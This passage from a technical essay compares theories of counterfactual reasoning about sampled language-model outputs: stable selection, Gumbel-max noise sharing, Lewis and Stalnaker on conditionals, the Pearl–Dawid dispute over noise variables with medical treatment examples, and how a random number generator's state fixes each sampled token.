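0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88,

which is well above 0.7. The Gumbel-max model replaces B with A only a quarter of the time, so its average is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.

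We can trace the excess by counting switches. Under the simple semantics, B changes to A on 28% of all occasions and A changes to B on 18%, so A becomes ten percentage points more likely. Stable selection rules out changes from A to B, but B still changes to A on 28% of all occasions. The Gumbel-max model also rules out changes from A to B, and it reduces changes from B to A to 10%.

The three-token example gives a similar result. The table shows the probability of token 2 under the alternative prompt. Its last column is for a deterministic model that satisfies both stability and monotonicity.

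| Token actually produced | How often | Simple semantics | Stable selection | Gumbel-max | Stable and monotone model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The simple semantics passes the test because every distribution in the average is the ordinary one. Every deterministic model with the right probabilities also passes, whatever its noise. The prompt does not affect the noise, and each noise value leads to exactly one output under the actual prompt, so inferring the noise from each possible output and averaging the results recovers the original noise distribution. Under the alternative prompt, this distribution gives the model's ordinary probabilities. Oberst and Sontag use this argument to prove that the average reward under a new treatment policy equals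 the average of the counterfactual rewards over the observed histories. Stable selection fails the test, so no choice of noise can reproduce it.

The test also accounts for the Gumbel-max tilt. Let a be the probability of token 2 when the model actually produced token 0, and b its probability when the model produced token 1. Stability leaves 0.3 of token 2's probability to come from these two kinds of occasion, so

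0.3a + 0.4b = 0.3.

A model that keeps token 0 more often has a smaller a, so it needs a larger b. For b to be 0.6, a must be 0.2, which means the model keeps token 0 80% of the time when it appeared. The Gumbel-max model keeps it 87% of the time, so its b is 0.65. Beckers is right that the appearance of token 1 gives no obvious reason for the tilt. The reason is that the tilt offsets how often the Gumbel-max model keeps token 0 when token 0 appeared.

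Stable selection's error does not disappear as the two prompts become more alike. If A's probability rises only from 0.6 to 0.601, stable selection gives A an average counterfactual probability of 0.84. The error is larger in the earlier example with equally likely numbers from 1 to 1,000, where the alternative prompt makes 1 very slightly less likely and 2 very slightly more likely. If the model actually output 3, only 2 and 3 are possible under stable selection, and they are almost equally likely, so the model switches to 2 about half the time. The same happens with each of the other unchanged numbers, so 2 has an average counterfactual probability of about 50%, although its ordinary probability is about 0.1%.

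### The connection with imaging

Beckers identifies the restricted distribution with a method that philosophers call Bayesianized imaging. David Lewis introduced imaging to assign probabilities to counterfactual statements. To suppose that something is true, we move the probability of each possible world where it is false to the most similar world where it is true. If several worlds are equally similar, Joyce (2009), in *Causal reasoning and backtracking*, proposes dividing the probability among them in proportion to how likely they already were. He withdraws an earlier suggestion that they should receive equal shares, because we may have good reasons to think one of two equally similar worlds more likely than the other. Removing the disallowed tokens and rescaling the rest divides the removed probability in the same way.

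Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, writes the result of imaging as

P(w after imaging) = Σ P(w′) × P(w | S(w′)),

where the sum runs over all worlds w′ and S(w′) is the set of worlds most similar to w′ in which the supposition is true. If each world consists of a prompt and an output, and the model actually received x, this is the same sum as in the averaging test. Pearl proves that imaging agrees with an ordinary intervention if worlds that share the same history up to the change count as equally similar. Joyce likewise holds that, for causal questions, similarity should ignore everything downstream of the supposed cause.

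Stable selection uses the model's output to decide which imagined outcomes are similar enough. Because the output is downstream of the prompt, this breaks the condition that similarity must not depend on anything downstream of the prompt, which explains how the averages can go wrong. A deterministic model can produce close outputs without breaking the condition. Its noise is not downstream of the prompt, so holding the noise fixed keeps part of the history the same.

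Pearl also shows that we can read any imaging operation as a policy someone could carry out. For stable selection, the policy is to run the model on the new prompt with a sampler that discards the disallowed tokens, much as top-k sampling discards unlikely ones. Beckers criticizes the Gumbel-max approach for assuming that a language model stays the same when its sampler changes. But a Gumbel-max sampler leaves all output probabilities unchanged, whereas one that carried out stable selection would change them.

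### Uses for a deliberately biased question

Beckers can reply that the answers to a deliberately biased question need not average to the ordinary distribution. Suppose someone who drives to work asks each day how long cycling would have taken, assuming it had taken about as long as the drive. The average of those answers over a year will not be the usual cycling time. Anyone who needs correct averages can use the simple semantics instead.

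This reply is consistent, but accepting it means that stable selection can't be used to estimate averages. Suppose A is the right answer to a question and B is a wrong one. The new prompt raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but the estimate from stable selection would be 88%, and collecting more data would not correct the error. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* estimates an average of this kind for a simple navigation task, using counterfactual results from up to 100 paths recorded under a poor policy to estimate the total reward of a better one. The Gumbel-max average is close to the true value, which also lies within the paper's own bounds. Researchers who share noise between language models to reduce the number of samples they need also rely on averages being correct.

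Someone editing a single text can read the result and decide whether to keep it, so the averages matter much less to them. They want the wording to stay close to the original, but stable selection keeps the original token less often than the Gumbel-max model does.

| Method | Original token kept, two-token example | Original token kept, three-token example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple semantics | 54% | 30% |
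| Stable selection | 72% | 42% |
| Gumbel-max | 90% | 56% |
| Maximal coupling | 90% | 60% |

We can get both closeness and correct averages without modelling noise. Haugh and Singal search only over joint distributions that match the ordinary probabilities on each side, so any that satisfies stability also passes the averaging test.

A standard rule from probability theory produces a maximal coupling of this kind. If the actual token's probability changes from p to q, the rule keeps the token when q is at least p, and otherwise keeps it with probability q/p. If it doesn't keep the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probabilities rose, in proportion to the size of each rise. In the three-token example, the rule always keeps tokens 0 and 2, and replaces token 1 with token 2 three quarters of the time. Token 2's overall probability is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.6, as required.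 Small changes in the probabilities have small effects, so a model that output 3 in the earlier example would output 3 again. The rule requires the two next-token distributions and fresh random numbers, but nothing from the sampler's original run. It is not a selection function, because it changes the relative probabilities of the tokens that remain.

The rule handles one alternative prompt at a time, and its results for several prompts may be inconsistent with each other, as in the earlier example with three colours. Consistency across all the prompts requires a joint distribution over their results, which a single function with shared noise provides.

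## Whether a chance event has one counterfactual outcome

A joint distribution over the results for every prompt assumes that, on any given occasion, there is exactly one output the model would have produced for each prompt. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives an example that makes this assumption easy to question. A language model invents an employee called Jamie, a 28-year-old man who works as a software engineer. If the text had read "woman" instead of "man", the model could have written "software engineer" or "nurse". In the deterministic representation, the noise on that occasion determines which it would have written. In the nondeterministic representation, it might have written either, and there is no fact about which it would have been.

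### "Would" and "might"

Philosophers disagreed about this long before language models existed. Their dispute concerns conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any supposition A and outcome B, either B would have happened if A had, or B would not have happened if A had.

Robert Stalnaker accepted the principle in his 1968 theory of conditionals. In that theory, a counterfactual is about the one possible world that is most similar to ours among those where A is true. B either happens in that world or doesn't, so one of the two statements must be true.

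David Lewis rejected the principle in *Counterfactuals* (1973), because several worlds can be equally similar to ours. Suppose a fair coin stayed in someone's pocket. Worlds where they tossed it and it landed heads seem no closer to ours than worlds where it landed tails. Roughly, Lewis's rule is that B would have happened only if it happens in all of the closest worlds, and that B might have happened if it happens in at least one. So if tossed, the coin might have landed heads and might have landed tails, but it is false that it would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails.

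Beckers brings the dispute into causal models with the earlier example of the untreated patient. Let X = 1 stand for treatment and Y = 1 for recovery. Square brackets mark what happens in every outcome that the model allows after a change, and angle brackets mark what happens in at least one. Any deterministic model of the patient must satisfy

[X ← 1] Y = 1 or [X ← 1] Y = 0.

Either she would have recovered or she would have died. In the nondeterministic model, neither of these is true, and instead

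⟨X ← 1⟩ Y = 1 and ⟨X ← 1⟩ Y = 0.

She might have recovered, and she might have died.

The deterministic commitment comes from an axiom that Beckers labels "at most one outcome":

⟨X ← x⟩ φ implies [X ← x] φ,

where φ is any statement about the result. Under this axiom, anything that might have happened after a change would have happened. Conditional excluded middle follows once we add that every change has at least one outcome. Beckers keeps the requirement of at least one outcome and drops the axiom. Deterministic models with causal loops can have several solutions, so they break the axiom too, but they still satisfy a narrower version that applies when the supposition fixes every variable except one. Beckers regards the narrower version as the same commitment in a special case.

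On Lewis's view, hardly any "would" statement about sampled text is true. Even if a token has a probability of 0.999 under the new prompt, the model might have written something else, so it is false that it would have written that token. Beckers accordingly asks what the output *might* have been. Some "would" statements are true under top-p sampling. If p is 0.9 and one token has a probability of 0.95, the sampler discards all the others, so the model would certainly have written that token.

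Lewis's rule also affects how to interpret a counterfactual probability. In the three-token example, the simple semantics gives token 2 a probability of 0.6 under the alternative prompt. Someone who accepts conditional excluded middle can read this as the probability that the statement "if the prompt had been different, the model would have produced token 2" is true. On Lewis's rule that statement is false, so the 0.6 has to be part of the statement itself, as in "if the prompt had been different, token 2 would have had a 0.6 chance of appearing."

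Beckers uses the same distinction to explain why two versions of the nondeterministic theory give different answers when a question combines several counterfactuals. In the version with sealed envelopes, the model would have produced exactly one output for each prompt, and the probability measures our uncertainty about which one. In the version that updates the probability tables, the probability is the chance of an output in the imagined draw.

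The envelopes therefore satisfy conditional excluded middle and still give token 2 a probability of 0.6. One can accept the principle without accepting the Gumbel-max model's probability of 15/23 or the view that different prompts share noise.

Stalnaker's 1981 defence of conditional excluded middle allows that nothing may determine which of several possible worlds is closest. It is then true that the model would have produced either token 0 or token 2, but not definitely true of either token that the model would have produced it. The principle therefore doesn't require a hidden fact about what the model would have done. A structural causal model makes a stronger claim, because its noise has a definite value that determines which token would have been produced.

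### A bet that does not affect the toss

Philosophers credit Sidney Morgenbesser with a case in which a chance event seems to have a definite counterfactual outcome. A spectator declines to bet on a coin toss, and the coin then lands heads purely by chance. Most people say the spectator would have won if they had bet on heads, even though the outcome was not yet determined when they declined.

This answer is hard to justify in a theory that compares whole worlds. If the bet had been made, the laws of nature would have allowed tails just as readily as heads, so the theory must explain why the worlds with heads are closer. Many philosophers appeal to causation, arguing that we should keep the actual outcome of the toss because the bet would not have influenced it.

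*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, by Fausto Barbero, contains a case with the same structure. Alice stands still while Bob, on a distant planet, tosses a coin and gets heads. We ask what would have happened if Alice had jumped. If we keep only the values of variables that have no causes in the model, such as Bob's decision to toss, and recompute everything else, tails becomes possible again because the law for the coin allows both results. Yet Alice's jump could not have affected the coin. Barbero avoids this problem by holding fixed everything that is not downstream of the change, so the coin still lands heads. Beckers's theory gives the same result, as does a structural causal model, which reuses the noise. In all three theories, the spectator would have won.

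The theories can give different answers when the toss depends causally on what was changed. In another of Barbero's examples, Bob has two coins, tosses the first and gets heads. Barbero and Beckers both hold that if he had tossed the second instead, it might have landed either way. In a structural causal model, some noise value must determine how the second coin would have landed, although it need not have landed the same way as the first.

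The prompt affects a sampled token by changing the probabilities from which the sampler draws. The deterministic representation splits the draw into noise and a function that combines the noise with the probabilities. The prompt affects the function's output but not the noise, so the noise resembles Morgenbesser's coin, and changing the prompt is like changing the bet. The nondeterministic representation has no separate noise, so changing the prompt is more like having Bob pick up the other coin.

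Morgenbesser's case therefore supports reusing the noise only if the sampler contains something that the prompt doesn't affect. We are confident about the spectator's bet because we know that the bet and the toss are separate events, but we can't assume that a prompt and a draw are separate.

### Supposing what actually happened

Barbero and Beckers agree about Bob's second coin, but they still disagree about the first, which he actually tossed and which landed heads. If we suppose that he tossed it, Beckers holds that it would have landed heads, while Barbero allows that it could have landed tails. Beckers therefore accepts, and Barbero rejects, what philosophers call conjunction conditionalization, the principle that if A and B are both true, then B would have been true if A had been.

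One of Barbero's two reasons for rejecting it is that an intervention cannot reproduce the actual world. Bob originally chose the first coin for his own reasons, but in the imagined case something outside the model makes him toss it.

The other reason is practical. Suppose the Swiss government tosses a coin, having decided to declare war on Luxembourg if it lands tails, and it lands heads. In Beckers's theory, it is true that if the government had tossed the coin, there would have been no war. A policymaker who relied on this might conclude that deciding by coin toss is safe. In Barbero's theory, a toss might lead to war, so a policymaker who relied on it would know the risk. Barbero also reports a reply suggested by Beckers, that counterfactuals are about the past, so their predictive power in deterministic models may only be a lucky accident.

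The Swiss example shows that Beckers's counterfactuals are a bad guide to policy, but we can already use the interventional question for that. The same is true of a language model that refused a dangerous request. Someone reviewing the incident can say that, given that request on that occasion, the model would have refused, because it did, while someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know how often it refuses in new runs. If we also say that the model might have complied on the past occasion, we lose a way of telling these questions apart.

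Barbero's point about outside interference hardly applies to prompts, because a language model's probabilities do not depend on who supplied the prompt or why.

Two other nondeterministic theories make less use of what actually happened. The philosopher Tomasz Wysocki assesses statements against a whole causal model rather than a particular history, so the output that a language model actually produced plays no role. According to Beckers, Wysocki's theory counts one variable as a parent of another only if it can change which values the other can take. Beckers objects that a cause may change only how probable those values are. In a language model, a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability after every text, so no token would count as a parent of any later one unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens.

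Joseph Halpern and Spencer Peters replace the equations with a list of the possible outcomes of each intervention under each set of background conditions. The only requirement is that the intervened variables take their assigned values. Such a list could allow a language model to write "blue" and then "sea" after a prompt, but rule out "sea" when someone sets the first word to "blue". Barbero and Beckers both exclude this combination. Halpern and Peters accept it so that their framework can handle infinitely many variables and systems without ordinary causal equations. These advantages matter little for text generation, because the network and sampler already supply a rule for each step.

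### Keeping part of the noise

The choice between reusing the noise and drawing again need not be all or nothing. In 2015, the psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed a model of human counterfactual judgments in which people carry over some of the hidden factors and imagine the others afresh. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, write their rule for each noise variable as

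P(u\* | u) = s × 1[u\* = u] + (1 − s) × P(u\*),

where u is the actual value, u\* is the imagined one, and 1[u\* = u] equals 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The noise keeps its value with probability s, and otherwise gets a fresh value from its original distribution. Lucas and Kemp call s "stability", but it has nothing to do with counterfactual stability. Setting s to 1 gives Pearl's method, and setting it to 0 makes the actual noise irrelevant.

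We can apply Lucas and Kemp's rule to the three-token example by treating all the Gumbel noise at a position as one variable, although they did not design the rule for language models. The table shows the probability of token 2 under the alternative prompt.

| Token actually produced | How often | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
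| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The averages are correct for every s because kept noise and fresh noise have the same overall distribution. A user could therefore adjust how closely the counterfactual follows the original without the bias that stable selection introduces.

When s is 0, the answers for the alternative prompt match the simple semantics, but the answers for the actual prompt do not. If the model produced token 1 and we suppose the same prompt, Beckers gives token 1 a probability of 1. The partial-noise rule gives it s + (1 − s) × 0.4, which is 0.7 when s is 0.5 and 0.4 when s is 0. For any s below 1, the rule is therefore consistent with Barbero's position that supposing what actually happened can change the result.

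Even a high s may not keep a long text close to the original wording. When s is 0.9, the first token to get fresh noise is, on average, the tenth. Fresh noise often produces the same token anyway, especially if the model is nearly certain of it. But once one token differs, the distributions for all later tokens can differ too.

### Changing the past instead of the laws

von Kügelgen and colleagues treat Lucas and Kemp's rule as a special case of a wider framework for what philosophers call backtracking counterfactuals. In a deterministic world, for something to have happened differently, either the laws must have failed or the earlier conditions must have been different. Pearl's interventions correspond to a failure of the laws, since they replace an equation and leave the noise alone. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the noise.

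The paper illustrates the difference with three equations:

X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃.

Suppose X is 1, Y is 2 and Z is 2, so the noise values must be 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? If we intervene on Y, X stays at 1 and Z becomes 3. If we backtrack, we explain the change in Y by a change in the noise. Raising U₂ to 2 also makes Z equal to 3. Raising U₁ to 2 instead makes X equal to 2 and Z equal to 4. Raising both by 0.5 makes Z equal to 3.5. To choose among these explanations or average over them, we need a distribution over the imagined noise given the actual noise.

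One family of distributions that von Kügelgen and colleagues propose is

P(u\* | u) ∝ P(u\*)^α × exp(−β d(u\*, u)),

where d measures the distance between the two noise values, and α and β control how much weight to give to the original probabilities and to closeness. With α at 1 and β at 0, the imagined noise is a fresh draw. As β increases, it stays closer and closer to its actual value. The authors consider this more flexible than Lucas and Kemp's rule, which either copies a noise value exactly or ignores it.

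The added flexibility can distort the averages. von Kügelgen and colleagues state that the noise keeps its overall distribution if moving from u to u\* is as likely as moving from u\* to u, but their numerical example contradicts this. In the example, the original noise is normal with variance 1, and the imagined noise differs from it by an independent normal amount with variance σ², so the imagined noise has variance 1 + σ². If we disturbed the noise in a Gumbel-max sampler in the same way, unlikely tokens would appear too often, much as they do at a higher temperature. Lucas and Kemp's cruder rule avoids this problem.

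A changed prompt requires no backtracking, because nothing inside the language model causes the prompt, but a token in the middle of an output does have causes there. When we force "blue" to become "purple", the preceding words stay the same. If we instead ask how the model might have chosen "purple" by itself, the earlier words might have been different too, perhaps because the reply had begun with flowers. The two approaches give the same continuation if we attribute "purple" entirely to the noise at its own position and keep the rest of the noise unchanged.

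### How people answer

Experiments suggest that people use both approaches. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues, in 2013 work quoted by von Kügelgen and colleagues, found that people backtrack more often when a question explicitly asks them to consider the causes of the imagined event. Most people do not backtrack when the question asks directly about the event's effects. Lance Rips and Brian Edwards found in the same year that people use the context, the exact wording and how deterministic the mechanism is to infer how the imagined event most likely came about. A 2014 study suggested that people prefer to backtrack only when doing so makes the counterfactual true.

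These findings make it unlikely that ordinary usage follows a single rule for carrying noise over to the imagined case. They are also a reason to word questions about language models carefully. "What would the model have written after 'purple'?" is about effects, while "What if the model had preferred purple?" encourages people to imagine a different history.

Another experiment, which Tsirtsis and colleagues describe, measured how people answer when uncertain about the outcome. Participants watched clips in which ball A hit ball B and B went through a gate. They rated, from 0 to 100, whether B would have missed the gate without A, and whether A had caused B to go through. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.96 across the clips. The researchers explain the ratings with a model that removes A from the scene, simulates B's path several times with small random variations, and counts how often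 B misses.

The result is good evidence that people's causal judgments follow their counterfactual ones, but it does not show whether people accept conditional excluded middle. A participant who gives a rating of 70 could believe that there is a fact about whether B would have missed, and be 70% confident that it would have. Or they could believe that B would have had a 70% chance of missing, with no fact about which outcome would have happened. The first reading is natural for rolling balls, because the physics determines where B would have gone. People might answer differently about a coin toss or a sampled word, because they may doubt that anything determines the outcome.

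## Whether the noise variables stand for anything real

Judea Pearl assumes that something always determines the outcome of an apparently random process, and that noise variables stand for it. The statistician Philip Dawid thinks we seldom have good reason to believe this. They have argued about it since 2000, mostly using medical examples. Beckers offers a theory intended as a compromise. The dispute matters for language models because the deterministic representation uses the same noise values in the imagined case as in the actual one, which makes sense only if those values stand for something in the system.

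### Pearl's case for functions and Dawid's objection

In *Causality* (2009), Pearl adopts the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's view that the laws of nature are deterministic and that events look random only because we do not know all the conditions behind them.

Pearl prefers this view partly because it is more general. We can rewrite any table of probabilities as a function with random inputs, usually in many ways, while he thinks a table can only approximate a function. He also thinks the view fits human intuition, since the few quantum experiments that conflict with it cause surprise and disbelief. Most important here, he claims that only functions let us define statements such as "the headache went away because of the aspirin", which involve what would have happened otherwise.

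The argument from generality is weak. As Galhotra and Halpern note, a function is a table whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so each form can express the other. Rewriting a table as a function adds noise variables, and the dispute is about whether they stand for anything real.

Dawid objected in 2000 that functional models give each patient a fixed pair of outcomes, one with treatment and one without. He called such models fatalistic. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, so we cannot learn from data how the two are related, even though our conclusions may depend on it. He also proposed a rule, which he named Jeffreys's Law, that models we cannot distinguish by observation should lead to the same conclusions. The six vocabulary orders of inverse transform sampling violate this rule, because they give different counterfactual answers even though we cannot distinguish them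 by their outputs.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that the model looks fatalistic only if the noise stands for a person's identity. If it stands for every condition that might affect the person's reaction, including conditions that arise after treatment, then it is not strange for the noise to determine the result. He compared counterfactuals to Ohm's law, which gives the voltage across a resistor at currents other than the one now flowing, although nobody can pass two currents through it at once. He thought science needs such speculation about things no one has observed, and gave the example of Eratosthenes, a Greek who measured the radius of the earth even though Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks did.

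Pearl also argued that some counterfactuals are testable. Suppose someone takes aspirin and their headache goes away. Pearl treats the probability that the headache would have persisted without aspirin as a prediction about that person's next headache. If we follow people through a series of headaches, those whom aspirin has already helped should benefit from it more often than average. The test assumes that a person's characteristics stay the same from one headache to the next.

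A language model's noise has no such lasting characteristics, because every new run normally uses new random numbers. A model that wrote "blue" yesterday is no more likely than usual to write it today. If we treat the counterfactual as a prediction about the next run, its probability is therefore just the ordinary probability given the new prompt, as in the simple semantics. The prediction changes if someone restores the recorded state of the random number generator, as Chatzi and colleagues do, because the next run then reuses the old noise. Anyone can then check what the sampler produces.

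### The argument over personal treatment decisions

The dispute resumed in 2023 over the practical question of which patients doctors should treat. In *Personalized decision making*, Mueller and Pearl (2023) argue that doctors should consider how the individual patient would respond, not only how similar patients respond on average. They claim that combining a randomized trial with records of what patients choose for themselves can reveal who benefits.

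In their example, a trial tests a drug for a deadly disease. About 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures are nearly the same for men and women. The probability of benefit is the probability that a patient would live with the drug and die without it, which Pearl calls the probability that the treatment is both necessary and sufficient.

Let p be the probability of survival with the drug and q the probability without it. Some patients may survive either way, and the drug may kill some who would otherwise have lived. Patients who survive either way count towards both p and q, so p − q is the share whom the drug saves minus the share whom it kills. The share it saves is therefore at least p − q. It also cannot exceed p, the share who live with the drug, or 1 − q, the share who die without it:

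max(0, p − q) ≤ P(benefit) ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

In the example, the drug saves between 28% and 49% of patients. If it saves 28%, it kills nobody, and if it saves 49%, it kills 21%.

The records of patients' own choices narrow this range. Among both men and women, 70% choose the drug. Of the women, 27% of those who choose it survive, compared with 70% of those who refuse it. Of the men, 70% survive whether they choose the drug or refuse it. The remaining entries in the table follow by subtraction from the trial's totals, if people with the same intention respond to a treatment the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it.

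| Group | Share of that sex | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would refuse it | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Men who would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would refuse it | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The drug therefore saves about 28% of women and kills none, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The trial alone could not show this difference.

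In their response, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Stephen Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". They object that fixed outcomes make sense only in a fully deterministic universe, and that even there it is hard to account for conditions that arise after treatment. Doctors have limited information in any case, so their predictions must be probabilities. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's counterfactual analysis of treatment decisions "utterly meaningless".

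Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud argue in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that when the outcome is death, a counterfactual approach will generally lead to more deaths than one based on survival rates. Suppose a policymaker does not know which men would choose the drug, and counts killing a patient as three times as bad as failing to save one. The drug then scores 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.14, so the policymaker withholds it from all men, and 21% of them survive instead of 49%.

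But if doctors know what each patient would choose, the survival rates in the table are enough to show that they should give the drug to all the women and to the men who would choose it. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud say that Mueller and Pearl used the records of patients' choices only in the counterfactual analysis. They prove that the two approaches always agree about harm when both use the same information.

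Their result undermines the claim that doctors need counterfactuals to choose treatments. It doesn't show that counterfactuals are meaningless, and it doesn't apply to questions that aren't about choosing a treatment, such as whether the drug killed a particular patient or what a language model would have written last week.

### Beckers's middle course

Beckers agrees with Dawid that causal models should not contain variables that stand for nothing real, but also with Pearl that counterfactuals can have a general definition. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* therefore considers only models that are realistic and causally complete.

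In a realistic model, every variable represents a property that we understand and know to exist, and any combination of the variables' values makes sense. Pearl's noise variables do not always meet this standard. He has written that a noise value may stand either for the characteristics that affect how a person responds or for the person's name, which is only a label for the case rather than a real property.

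Causal completeness is stricter than the usual requirement that a model include every common cause of two or more of its variables. It also requires the model to include causes that affect only one variable, because these too may carry information about what would have happened.

Pearl assumes that we can always make a realistic model deterministic by adding more variables. Beckers proves that we sometimes can't, even if the world is deterministic. For example, suppose a device has six possible states, each state makes it show a different colour, and no finer description of the device exists. A model of it has two variables, the colour and whether the device is in state 1. If the device is in state 1, the colour is certain. Otherwise, five colours are possible, so the model has to give them probabilities.

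To make the colour a function, we would need another variable for which of the other five states the device is in. In a realistic model, this variable must have a value even when the device is in state 1, and each of its values must describe a different real property. State 1 would then come in several versions, which contradicts the assumption that the six states are the finest description. When the device is in state 1, the extra variable could only represent which state it would have been in otherwise, and nothing in the device corresponds to that.

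A critic could respond by choosing better variables and putting all six states in the model. Beckers replies that nobody has a criterion for choosing variables that doesn't already assume what the critic wants to prove. Many useful concepts, such as inflation or civil war, also have no agreed translation into finer detail. This reply is convincing for economics, but less so for the device, where the better variable is known. The proof shows that adding noise to existing variables can't make every model deterministic, but it leaves open the option of replacing those variables.

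### The same example with independent outcomes

In the envelope version of Beckers's theory, each patient has one envelope for the outcome with the drug and another for the outcome without it. If the model includes every cause, no omitted cause can link the two outcomes, so they are independent.

The probability that the drug is both necessary and sufficient is then the probability of surviving with it times the probability of dying without it:

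p(1 − q) = 0.49 × 0.79 = 0.387.

We can reach the same number without assuming that both outcomes exist. Suppose a share t of patients take the drug. A patient whom the drug would benefit either took it and survived, or did not take it and died. Those who took it and survived make up tp of all patients, and each would have died without it with probability 1 − q. Those who went without it and died make up (1 − t)(1 − q), and each would have survived with it with probability p. The total is

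tp(1 − q) + (1 − t)(1 − q)p = p(1 − q),

so the share who take the drug makes no difference. Beckers proves that the theory with updated probability tables and the theory with independent outcomes agree on this quantity.

Mueller and Pearl's example shows how much completeness matters. If we leave out what patients would choose, independence implies that about 10% of men would survive whether or not they took the drug (0.49 × 0.21). But the table shows that none would. Independence fails here because the omitted choice links the two outcomes. We can correct the error by applying p(1 − q) separately to each group in the table and averaging the results.

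| Probability of benefit | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes, intention left out | 39% | 39% |
| Independent outcomes, intention included | 28% | 49% |
| Pearl's range from the trial alone | 28% to 49% | 28% to 49% |
| Pearl's answer from the trial and patients' choices | 28% | 49% |

The single answer of 39% was wrong for both sexes, while Pearl's range contained the right answer each time. A range is therefore safer when we are unsure that a model is complete. In each group, one of the two treatments has a certain result, so the outcomes cannot be linked. This means the agreement between the second and fourth rows is not evidence for independence.

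### Others who reached the same rule

Galhotra and Halpern start from Pearl's idea that causal mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that we can change one without changing the others. They strengthen this by requiring statistical independence, both between variables and between the rows of one variable's probability table. They prove that every functional model meeting this requirement gives the same counterfactual probabilities, and Beckers proves that these match the theory with independent outcomes. Researchers who can observe all the relevant causes can estimate these counterfactual probabilities without an experiment, because they depend only on ordinary probabilities.

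Autonomy alone does not justify the stronger requirement. We can replace either of two lamps without touching the other, but they will still fail together if they share an unreliable power supply.

Statisticians had suggested similar rules much earlier. In a comment on Dawid's 2000 article, James Robins and Sander Greenland replaced each patient's fixed outcomes with a probability of each outcome under each treatment. They defined the outcome only for the treatment the patient received, and they assumed independence once the model included all causes. In 2012, Tyler VanderWeele and Robins applied the idea to sets of conditions that together produce an effect. A complete set always produces the effect in the deterministic version, but in theirs a random switch determines whether it does so for a given person on a given occasion. They considered the case in which the switches for different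 sets are independent.

In his 2000 article, even Dawid suggested treating outcomes under different treatments as independent, given every relevant condition. He and Monica Musio returned to the suggestion in 2022 and used it to calculate single values for probabilities of causation. Beckers takes this wide agreement as a sign that the rule is plausible. But the agreement is only that outcomes are independent if the model is complete, which doesn't establish which models are complete.

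These theories answer Pearl's last reason for preferring functions. They define the probability that a patient would otherwise have died, without assuming that anything determined what would have happened. A functional model gives the same probabilities, but we can use its noise variables for calculation without believing that they exist.

### Whether a language model's causes are all known

A complete description of a system running a language model includes the random number generator, which supplies a number to the sampler before each token is drawn. This number sits in the computer's memory, and a programmer can change it and the prompt independently. It therefore meets Beckers's standard for a realistic variable, and it helps determine the token. Beckers considers language models causally complete because people built them, whereas nobody can list every cause of a patient's recovery.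 But a causal model that leaves out the number is incomplete in the same way as the drug model without patients' intentions.

Once we add the generator's number to the model, the token becomes a function of its causes. Beckers accepts Pearl's method for realistic models of this kind, so the two sides no longer disagree about the calculation. If the system uses inverse transform sampling with the vocabulary in numerical order, the answer for token 2 in the three-token example is 0.75, assuming the generator would have supplied the same number. The simple semantics gives 0.6 because it leaves that number out.

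The same would be true if the number came from a physical source of randomness, such as a quantum device, because the number would exist before the sampler used it and the prompt would not have influenced it. In Beckers's own theory, the number would therefore keep its value under a different prompt, just as Morgenbesser's coin would land the same way under a different bet.

The argument supports treating noise variables as real only when the system uses them to generate text. Hindsight sampling can also infer Gumbel values for a text from a sampler that doesn't use Gumbel noise, but by Beckers's standard those values are as artificial as the unopened envelopes.

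Beckers describes language models at a higher level, where each token is a chance event with no further cause. The model is then complete, but only because the description leaves out the generator. We can no longer argue that the model is complete because people built the system, since they built the generator too. The proof about realistic variables does not support completeness either, because it shows that some systems contain no suitable noise for us to add, whereas a running sampler does contain it.

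The nondeterministic representation therefore depends on the claim that people who ask about a language model do not mean to include its random number generator. Beckers compares this to pool balls, which move deterministically although we rarely need a model that describes exactly how. The comparison works well for predictions about new outputs, because nobody knows the next random number in advance. It works less well for a question about one past shot, because we would need the balls' exact positions to know how a different shot would have gone.

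## What the sampling code in running systems does

A server can store the state of its random number generator. Whether that state is enough to determine what a language model would have written depends on how the software turns the generator's numbers into tokens. The method varies between programs, chips and versions of the same library.

### From a seed to a token

A pseudo-random number generator computes each new state from the previous one by a fixed rule, and the seed sets the first state. For example, a toy generator with 16 states multiplies its state by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16 as its new state. Its random number is the new state divided by 16. From a seed of 7, the new state is 6 and the random number is 0.375.

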